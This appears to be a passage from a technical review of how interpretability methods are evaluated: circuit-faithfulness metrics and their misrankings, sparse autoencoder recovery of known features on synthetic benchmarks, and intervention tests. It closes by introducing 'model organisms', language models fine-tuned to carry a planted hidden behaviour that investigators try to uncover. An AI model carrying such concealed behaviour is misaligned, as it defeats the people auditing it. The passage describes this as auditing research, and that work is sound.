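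Suppose the preference is 5 in the full network and 1 with everything ablated. A circuit with a preference of 4 then has a faithfulness of (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer might have a preference of 7, for a faithfulness of 1.5. Faithfulness has no upper limit, but the best value is 1 if the aim is to match the model.

The score also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and plot it against the share of edges kept, k. They summarise the curve in two ways:

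CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 2 up to half the network, falling in a straight line to 1 for the whole network, its CPR is better, at 1.75, but its CMD is much worse, at 0.75.

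Large circuits dominate both scores. Half the range of k lies above 50%, and the only measurement there is the full network, where faithfulness is 1 by definition. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50% would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is what random circuits get on GPT-2 Small. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at sizes up to 2% of the edges, and 1 from 5% upwards, would get a CMD of about 0.03. In GPT-2 Small, 2% is about 640 edges, so a method can get an excellent CMD even if it fails completely at the sizes a person could hope to read.

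*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection to CMD. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores, including some that work against the correct answer. A method that correctly identifies these edges will add them early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens its CMD. The objection is strongest for small circuits, where an opposing edge may enter before the edges it opposes.

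### What a perfect score leaves open

A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still miss edges or include irrelevant ones. In the earlier toy network, where either A or B is enough, a circuit with only A's edge has a faithfulness of 1 but a recall of 0.5. A circuit with both edges and 98 others that do nothing also has a faithfulness of 1, but its precision is 0.02.

Measuring faithfulness across circuit sizes partly addresses the second problem, because a method that ranks useless edges highly needs a larger circuit to reach the same score. It doesn't address the first. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly measure completeness (whether a circuit includes everything that matters) without knowing the true circuit. Some researchers instead remove the circuit and check that performance collapses. But removing only part of the true circuit is often enough to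 cause a collapse, so an incomplete circuit can pass this test.

### Comparing CMD with a known circuit

For this reason, MIB includes one semi-synthetic model. It is a transformer with six layers of four attention heads that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI through a chosen circuit. On this model they report AUROC over edges, and on ordinary language models they report CMD and CPR. The table compares AUROC with CMD for the same task in GPT-2 Small:

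| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP (mean ablation) | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP (optimal ablation) | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP (counterfactual ablation) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
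| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Optimal ablation replaces activations with learned constants. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep, much like subnetwork probing. The information flow routes method compares the vectors that components write and read, without intervening on the network. Node attribution patching is the counterpart of EAP for individual neurons.

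Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but the worst AUROC on the known circuit, where it ranks a true edge above a false one in only 28% of pairs. Choosing a method by its CMD on GPT-2 Small would therefore mean choosing the one that is worst at distinguishing true edges from false ones on the known circuit.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Across the eleven rows, the correlation between faithfulness and recovery of the known circuit's edges is 0.12 using CMD, with lower values counted as better, and 0.13 using CPR. On these figures, a method's faithfulness on GPT-2 Small is almost no guide to how well it finds those edges.

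However, this result depends heavily on one row, exact patching. Without it, the correlation between AUROC and CMD rises to 0.50. The correlation across all eleven rows is 0.69 if the CMD scores come from Qwen-2.5, a language model on which exact patching does badly (0.49). The estimate of 0.12 is also imprecise because it uses only eleven pairs, and its rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7. Exact patching may have some of its poor scores because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, or because it tests each edge alone.

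The AUROC and CMD scores also come from different networks. A method could find the right edges in GPT-2 Small and the wrong ones in the semi-synthetic model, and both scores would be correct. Calculating both scores on the same semi-synthetic models would remove this ambiguity, and using many models would show whether the result holds beyond one circuit.

The three versions of EAP allow a more controlled comparison because they differ only in their replacement values. The mean version has a slightly higher AUROC than the counterfactual version (0.78 against 0.73), but its CMD is about ten times worse. Mueller and colleagues expected the counterfactual version to do better on CMD because they evaluate every circuit with counterfactual ablation. CMD therefore partly measures whether discovery and evaluation used the same kind of ablation.

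Researchers still use CMD to judge new methods on models without known circuits. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it to compare an attribution method with MIB's baselines on Llama 3.1.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits for the same task in the same network. The circuits in each pair were the same size, so neither could do better just by keeping more of the network. Ten of the 14 tasks came from InterpBench, and the other four had published circuits in trained language models: IOI, year completion (Greater-Than), Python docstrings and acronyms.

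Each circuit S received two scores:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions), on 100 validation prompts

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit and the model agree, on 100 other prompts

F is the faithfulness score under test, and Q is the measure used to judge which circuit is better. On every task except Greater-Than, Q counts a circuit's answer as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. On Greater-Than, any year later than the starting year counts as correct. Q always uses resampling ablation, while Geng and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation for F. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

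The first test used circuits made by hand rather than by a discovery algorithm. Each was a task's reference circuit with between one component and 75% of its components swapped for others from outside it. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

Changing the ablation could make misranking much more common. On Greater-Than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, so choosing by F was no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit chosen by F had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average than the other circuit. Q always uses resampling, so some of this disagreement comes from the effect of ablation choice described earlier.

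Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. With resampling for both scores, the results were:

| Discovery method | Misranked, language-model tasks | Average loss in Q (points) | Misranked, InterpBench | Average loss in Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
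| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 13.2% | 2.0 | 16.2% | 0.1 |

Other faithfulness scores did no better. On the language-model tasks, the pooled rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

These rates overstate the problem because most of the losses are small. On a task such as IOI, Q comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each), so a loss of 1.1 points is about three answers. If two circuits are equally good and their Q scores differ only by chance, F will rank them in the opposite order about half the time, which doesn't indicate a flaw in F. Large mistakes are much rarer. On the language-model tasks, all three scores favored a circuit that was at least five points worse in 144 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits (0.9%), counting all three kinds of ablation.

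### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the network, and one circuit may perform better than another on the altered signals for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the discovery experiment that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals from outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, each containing 5% to 80% of the groups of signals they could restore. A selection counted only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

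This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, and these were typically the signals entering a single component. It also worked for 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, so replacement signals can distort a ranking even when they come from real prompts.

The experiment shows that these rankings depend on the signals around the circuit, as context distortion predicts. It is weaker evidence that the distortion systematically favours worse circuits. If the same search could overturn correct rankings just as easily, the 96 reversals would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals can give a circuit information it would not have computed by itself.

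### Is the better circuit the correct one?

The study's main weakness is that Q doesn't measure whether a circuit has the true edges. Q is a kind of faithfulness score, since it compares a circuit's answers with the model's while replacing everything outside the circuit. Under resampling, F and Q differ only in their prompts and in how they compare outputs.

Suppose the model gives one name a probability of 51% and another 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but its most likely name differs from the model's. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% has the same most likely name as the model, but a divergence of 0.49. The first circuit scores better on F and the second scores better on Q, and it isn't obvious that Q ranks them correctly.

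Some evidence suggests that Q is related to the true circuit. The ten InterpBench reference circuits have a Q of 97.3% to 100%. On IOI, the published circuit scores 99.0%, and average Q falls to 86.98% when 10% of its edges are replaced and to 53.0% when half are. Q can therefore detect serious damage to a circuit.

F is much less reliable for choosing among good circuits. EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the known circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks and matched it on the tenth, so scoring the known circuit above one of these alternatives would usually count as a misranking in the study. Geng and colleagues say their results show that F fails to rank circuits by behaviour, not that it fails to rank them by mechanism.

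Comparing the InterpBench reference circuits with their edited versions gives more direct evidence about edges. Under resampling, F ranked the circuit with the lower Q higher in at most 9.3% of these comparisons on any task, and the average loss in Q was below 0.4 points. Under zero ablation, this happened in 71.7% of comparisons on one task, with an average loss of 61 points. The reference circuit has a Q of 99.9% on that task, so F was mostly scoring a badly damaged circuit above the known one. Faithfulness clearly fails under zero ablation here, although Gupta and colleagues had already found that zeroing gives odd results in their models.

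Researchers could run a direct test on the same circuits. A circuit with 20% of its edges replaced has a precision and recall of 0.80 against the reference, and one with half replaced has 0.50. Researchers could use these values instead of Q to decide which circuit is better, then count how often F ranks the circuit with fewer correct edges higher.

### Circuits that reproduce only the right answers

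Average faithfulness can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the paper tested the published circuit and circuits found by ACDC, EAP-IG and edge pruning, which learns which edges to keep. Under mean ablation, these circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Random guessing would reproduce half of the errors, because the test offers only two names.

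The published circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2 Small's errors. The missed errors barely affect the faithfulness score because it is an average, and the model preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always gave the correct name would disagree with the model less than 1% of the time.

One possible explanation is that errors tend to be close decisions, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. In one test on difficult science questions, a Llama 3.1 circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the model's errors and 80.0% of all its correct answers, but only 46.7% of the equally close correct ones. Close decisions could therefore account for the whole gap in that test. On IOI, gaps remained in every configuration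 after this adjustment.

Some circuits reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. On the docstring task, EAP-IG's circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation. But a small gap between these rates isn't always a good sign. Switching the published docstring circuit from mean ablation to resampling reduced its gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because the circuit stopped reproducing many of the correct answers.

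Zhang and colleagues also identified some of what the published IOI circuit lacks. They searched for attention heads to add at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 head-position combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

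Some of the added heads carry information about the sentence's object to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name. In sentences such as "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information in these heads with information from "gave a snack to". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the circuit had reproduced the model's error only after the additions. The published circuit therefore leaves out heads that influence the model's choice, despite its high faithfulness. Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors can help reveal such omissions, but Zhang and colleagues consider passing this test necessary rather than sufficient, since a different mechanism could make the same mistakes.

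### Did the 2025 shared task improve recovery?

A shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on MIB's baselines, and three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains as notable but reports no AUROC on the known circuit for any submission. The results therefore show whether circuits became more faithful, but not whether the methods found more of the true edges.

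The highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small was 2.43, from a method that averages the scores of three versions of EAP and edge pruning. EAP-IG (inputs) scored 1.85, and exact patching 2.30. A CPR this high means the circuits prefer the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does. If a method returned a circuit that exactly matched the model, and kept matching it as more edges were added, its CPR could not exceed 1. Gains above 1 may help someone find the components that improve performance, but they are not evidence of a more accurate circuit.

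The gains in CMD were small. The best submissions scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, against 0.03 for EAP-IG. Even this difference is doubtful, because Arad and colleagues scored the submissions on MIB's private test set, but their baseline figures match those for the public set. On the private set, Mueller and colleagues had already reported 0.02 for the activation version of EAP-IG and 0.01 for exact patching.

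Faithfulness can change without any new information about the edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected edges from them. For CMD, they required a minimum share of edges with positive scores, tuned separately for each model and task. They also used integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score, instead of adding edges greedily. Together, these changes improved CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and worsened it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma-2. Since the edge scores stayed the same, their AUROC on a known circuit would not change.

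Nikankin and colleagues also found that integer programming raised the total edge score considerably but improved faithfulness only a little. They suggest that EAP-IG's scores differ from the edges' true importance, which would limit how much a better way of selecting edges can help. They could check this on the InterpBench models, which are small enough for integer programming and have known true edges.

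## How are recovered features checked against known features?

Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so researchers test feature-finding methods on artificial activations. They build these activations from directions they have chosen, then count how many of those directions a method finds. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a widely used method, often reconstruct such activations well but find few of the directions. A second kind of test starts with a hypothesis about the variables a real model uses and checks it by intervening on the model.

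### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector a as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives every dictionary entry, called a latent, a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. A latent fires if its score is above zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's score by that latent's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results to get the reconstruction â. The two b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises this loss:

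L = ‖a − â‖² + λS + αL_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error, S penalizes using many latents, and L_aux discourages latents that never fire. No term compares the latents with the true features, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. Researchers hope that if true features fire rarely, a description that uses few latents will use the true features.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they limit firing:

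- TopK keeps the k highest scores for each activation.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from only its first few hundred latents, which pushes general concepts into those latents.
- A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats.

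The average number of latents that fire at once is called L0.

### Three features in two dimensions

To make an artificial activation, researchers choose which features fire, give each one a strength c, and add up their directions:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N

To reproduce superposition, researchers choose more directions than dimensions, so some directions overlap. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three directions 120° apart: d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5) and d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5). If the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation is (0.17, 0.30).

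Suppose an SAE's encoder and decoder both use exactly these directions, with no offsets. Each latent's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation, or zero if that is negative. The first latent scores 0.30 and the second scores 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. The third latent's dot product is −0.15 − 0.15 = −0.30, so it also scores 0. All three features are present, but only one latent fires. If only one feature were present, the same SAE would recover it exactly.

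No method could identify the right answer with certainty here. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Features 1 and 2 alone, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, would therefore produce the same activation, and a method designed to use fewer features would return that explanation.

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning the true feature directions. Suppose it has four latents pointing up, down, left and right, and only "up" is a true feature. It can still reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, using at most two latents at a time.

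### Scoring directions and scoring firing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the dictionary's directions match the true ones. It pairs each latent w with a different feature d, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over them:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |w · d|

L is the number of latents and N is the number of features. All the vectors have length 1, so each term is the absolute value of a cosine similarity. The one-to-one pairing stops duplicate latents from inflating the score. If two latents copy d₁ and one copies d₂, every latent matches some feature perfectly, but the spare copy of d₁ is paired with d₃, at a similarity of 0.5, so the MCC is 2.5/3 = 0.83. A related score, uniqueness, is the number of different features that are the best match for some latent, divided by the number of latents. In this example it is 2/3.

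An MCC should be compared with the score expected by chance. The SAE with latents pointing up, down, left and right has an MCC of 0.91, although two of its three matches are off by 30°, because every direction in two dimensions is within 45° of one of these latents. MCC also averages over the shorter of the two lists, latents or features. An SAE with 4,096 latents can therefore get a perfect MCC on data with 16,384 features while missing three quarters of them, which makes MCC closer to precision than to recall.

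To score firing, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that happen when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. They calculate F1 for each latent and average the results. The SAE with the exact true directions would do this on feature 2:

| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Is feature 2 present? | Score of latent 2 | Does it fire? |
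|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | 0 | No |

Its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5, even though the dictionary's MCC is a perfect 1.

False alarms occur when two features' directions point partly the same way. If their cosine similarity is 0.15, one feature firing at strength 5 adds 0.75 to the score of the other feature's latent. An offset of −1 would prevent that false alarm, but the latent would then miss firings of its own feature weaker than 1.

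### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) introduces a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to one of 128 trees, just as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and never together with a sibling. Some features also tend to fire together, and a few fire far more often than the rest. On average, 34 features fire at once.

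Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they think a language model also has more features than any SAE has latents. They trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in between, with nearly equal results. Letting more latents fire raised recall and lowered precision.

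In two further experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, one score improved while another got worse. When the same features were packed into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse, apparently because they exploit accidental overlaps between directions. When the strength of each feature varied more, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to variable features having directions that stand out more, but weak firings that are hard to tell from overlap with other features.

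They also trained logistic regression classifiers on the activations, using the true firings as labels. On the 4,096 most frequent features, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974. Each classifier computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, as a single latent in a standard SAE does. A one-step encoder can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs didn't learn the right weights. One likely reason is that an SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent.

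### Good reconstruction with few true features

An SAE can fail to recover features even when it has enough latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

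When all features were equally common, reconstructions from BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations (an explained variance of about 0.67). Yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed limit on how many latents can fire for each activation, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to reach.

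When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in language models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The feature directions in these data are unusually crowded. For random directions, the average similarity to the closest other direction is about 0.37 here, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even 0.15 corresponds to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. The three designs that failed almost completely may therefore do better on real activations. Still, TopK succeeded, so the data contained enough information to recover the features.

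The two studies also rank SAE designs differently. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last of four, with an average similarity of 0.31 between true features and their closest latents at k = 20. TopK came first with 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first of five, but they did not test TopK, and they tuned the training of several designs for their data. The ranking evidently depends on how researchers train the SAEs.

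Rare features may need a different training rule. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent, the less often a latent fires, the more slowly it learns its direction. The paper's method rescales the updates to compensate. It also replaces the encoder with a process that repeatedly revises its estimate of which features are present, so that evidence for one explanation can lower the score of another. On SynthSAEBench, the method recovered directions more accurately and detected rare features better than standard designs, and its advantage grew as the directions became more crowded. Multi-step inference therefore doesn't have to fail as Matching Pursuit does.

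### Random baselines on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, where no answer key exists. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. For BatchTopK, the results were:

| Version | Explained variance | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
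| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept probing measures how well a classifier can identify a concept, such as the language of a text, from a single latent, where chance is 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

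The conclusion is sound, but the baselines are less random than they seem. A latent counts as "near random start" if its cosine similarity with its starting direction is at least 0.8, but it can still turn enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. Concept probing uses only the encoder, which is still trained when the decoder is restricted. When the encoder is random or the decoder is completely random, at least one score falls clearly below the trained SAE's.

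Korznikov and colleagues also report that restricted versions of TopK stay competitive on Gemma, and infer that TopK's advantage on synthetic data does not transfer to real activations. This doesn't follow, because if the scores can't detect whether an SAE has recovered true features, they can't show that TopK lost its advantage.

### Do the usual benchmarks track recovery?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, built synthetic versions of three common benchmarks, and checked whether each one ranked the SAEs in order of their true quality. He also measured how much each original benchmark's results vary across reruns on the same Gemma SAE.

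Besides concept probing, the benchmarks were:

- Spurious correlation removal: train a classifier that wrongly relies on a correlated concept, such as gender when predicting profession. Then switch off the latents for that concept and measure how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation: switch off the latents for one class and measure whether the classifier for that class suffers more than those for other classes.
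- Automated interpretability: ask a language model to describe a latent, and test whether the description predicts when the latent fires.
- RAVEL: the causal editing test used above.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 | Variation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 | 4.4% |
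| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 | 6.2% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 | 16% to 39% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 | 2.8% |
| Automated interpretability | Not testable | Not testable | 0.5% |
| RAVEL | Not testable | Not testable | 0.2% |

Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither has a synthetic version. Both give stable scores, but that alone does not show that they measure feature recovery.

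Chanin tested the spurious correlation removal benchmark on a perfect SAE, built from the true feature directions and firings. With 10 latents, where the benchmark otherwise looks acceptable, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, the scores of real SAEs on both this benchmark and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either.

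Concept probing tracks MCC fairly well, but it can't separate good SAEs from each other. With 16 latents and a single true feature as the target, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On Gemma, Chanin estimates that two single runs with one latent must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, but the trained BatchTopK SAE and the one with a random decoder differed by only 0.03. A newer version of the probing benchmark, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, varies by only 0.2% and was the most reliable benchmark he tested.

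Even the two measures of true quality, MCC and F1, don't always move together. As more latents fire, MCC stays high while F1 falls for most designs, so a benchmark can track one without tracking the other.

### When recovery is possible in theory

Cui and colleagues analyse a simplified SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. They prove that the true directions minimise the loss and recover every feature in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never fire together. This matches the example above, where the SAE failed only when several features were present.

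The proof assumes that no two directions point even partly the same way. At most 2D directions can meet this condition in a space of D dimensions. SynthSAEBench has 21 features per dimension, and Korznikov and colleagues' data have 32, so the theorem covers neither. Cui and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique only when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, and nobody knows how many features a real model has.

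A loss with the right minimum also helps little if training doesn't reach that minimum. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, address this with an algorithm that adjusts each latent's offset during training to control how often the latent fires. They prove that the algorithm finds all the features if the activations are sparse mixtures that satisfy certain conditions. They also apply a practical version to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where they could check whether different runs found the same features, but not whether those were the true features.

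Training SAEs to recover the same features can take much more data than training them to reach similar reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough for similar reconstruction, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. According to the paper's theory, reconstruction can be similar while features differ because more data makes the features converge only if training reaches the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. Even agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, since every run could merge the same two features that usually fire together.

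### Locating known variables by intervention

Researchers can also check recovered features without a complete list of known ones. They write a causal model, a simple program for the task, and search the network for one of the program's variables. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, one such program adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry variable is 1. If the program instead uses the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, it returns 32. The network should also answer 32 if researchers take the part of its activation that encodes the carry in 30 + 47 and copy it into the run on 17 + 25. The benchmark's metric, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network and the program agree after such swaps.

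Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to copy:

1. Choose a layer and a token, and start with a few random directions at right angles to each other.
2. Run the network on both inputs, and replace the first activation's values along those directions with the second's.
3. Compare the network's answer with the program's, and adjust the directions to reduce the mismatch.

Unlike interchange intervention training, DAS leaves the network's weights fixed.

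Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that select from a fixed set of candidates, either the raw dimensions of the activation or the features of published SAEs. These methods use the program to learn which candidates to swap, but can't change the candidates themselves. The scores below are percentages, averaged over layers:

| Variable and model | DAS | Raw dimensions | SAE features | Whole activation |
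|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer, Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

The first row comes from multiple-choice science questions. DAS did best on most variables, and SAE features were generally no better than raw dimensions. This is a serious result for SAEs, which are meant to provide better units than raw dimensions. But it applies only to the variables that Mueller and colleagues chose, and an SAE might represent other concepts well.

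The success of DAS is less surprising, since it trains its directions on the same measure that the benchmark uses to score them. The risk of training this way is that a misleading direction can also score well. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, DAS could return the misleading diagonal with a perfect score.

Low scores are ambiguous too. The carry scores for Gemma-2 are at chance, which could mean that the search failed, that the model stores the carry in a form no set of directions can capture, or that it doesn't use a carry. The program is a hypothesis about the model, so it is ground truth only in a network that researchers have built or trained to follow it.

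### What synthetic activations leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails when features are straight directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence about real models, because some of their features may not be straight directions, and nobody knows how many features they have or how strongly those features correlate.

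SynthSAEBench's largest omission is the network itself. The benchmark draws each activation independently, so there are no earlier tokens for attention or a recurrent state to process. Nothing downstream uses the activations, so researchers can't test whether a recovered direction affects behaviour. The typical length of the activations comes from one layer of the transformer Pythia-160m, but the rest of the data would be the same for a benchmark meant to represent Mamba. An MCC of 0.79 is therefore no evidence that an SAE works better on one architecture than on another, and studies that compare SAEs between Mamba and transformers have no known features to check their results against.

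Networks trained to follow a program could provide both a real architecture and known variables. But they have only a handful of variables, not thousands, so they would not test whether an SAE can separate features as crowded as those in SynthSAEBench.

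## What do models with planted behaviours show about interpretability tools?

Planted behaviours can show whether a tool helps someone discover what a model does, but not whether the tool finds the parts of the model responsible for it. Researchers create a "model organism" by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data) until it has an unusual behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to one company's staff. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know about the behaviour and check whether the investigator can identify it.

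The habit is ground truth because researchers chose it and can measure how often the model shows it. As with the planted watermarks described earlier, researchers don't know which circuit produces it, so they can't use it to score a circuit. An investigator might also discover the habit by chatting with the model, so the relevant measure is the tool's uplift, which is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it.

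### From one model to 56

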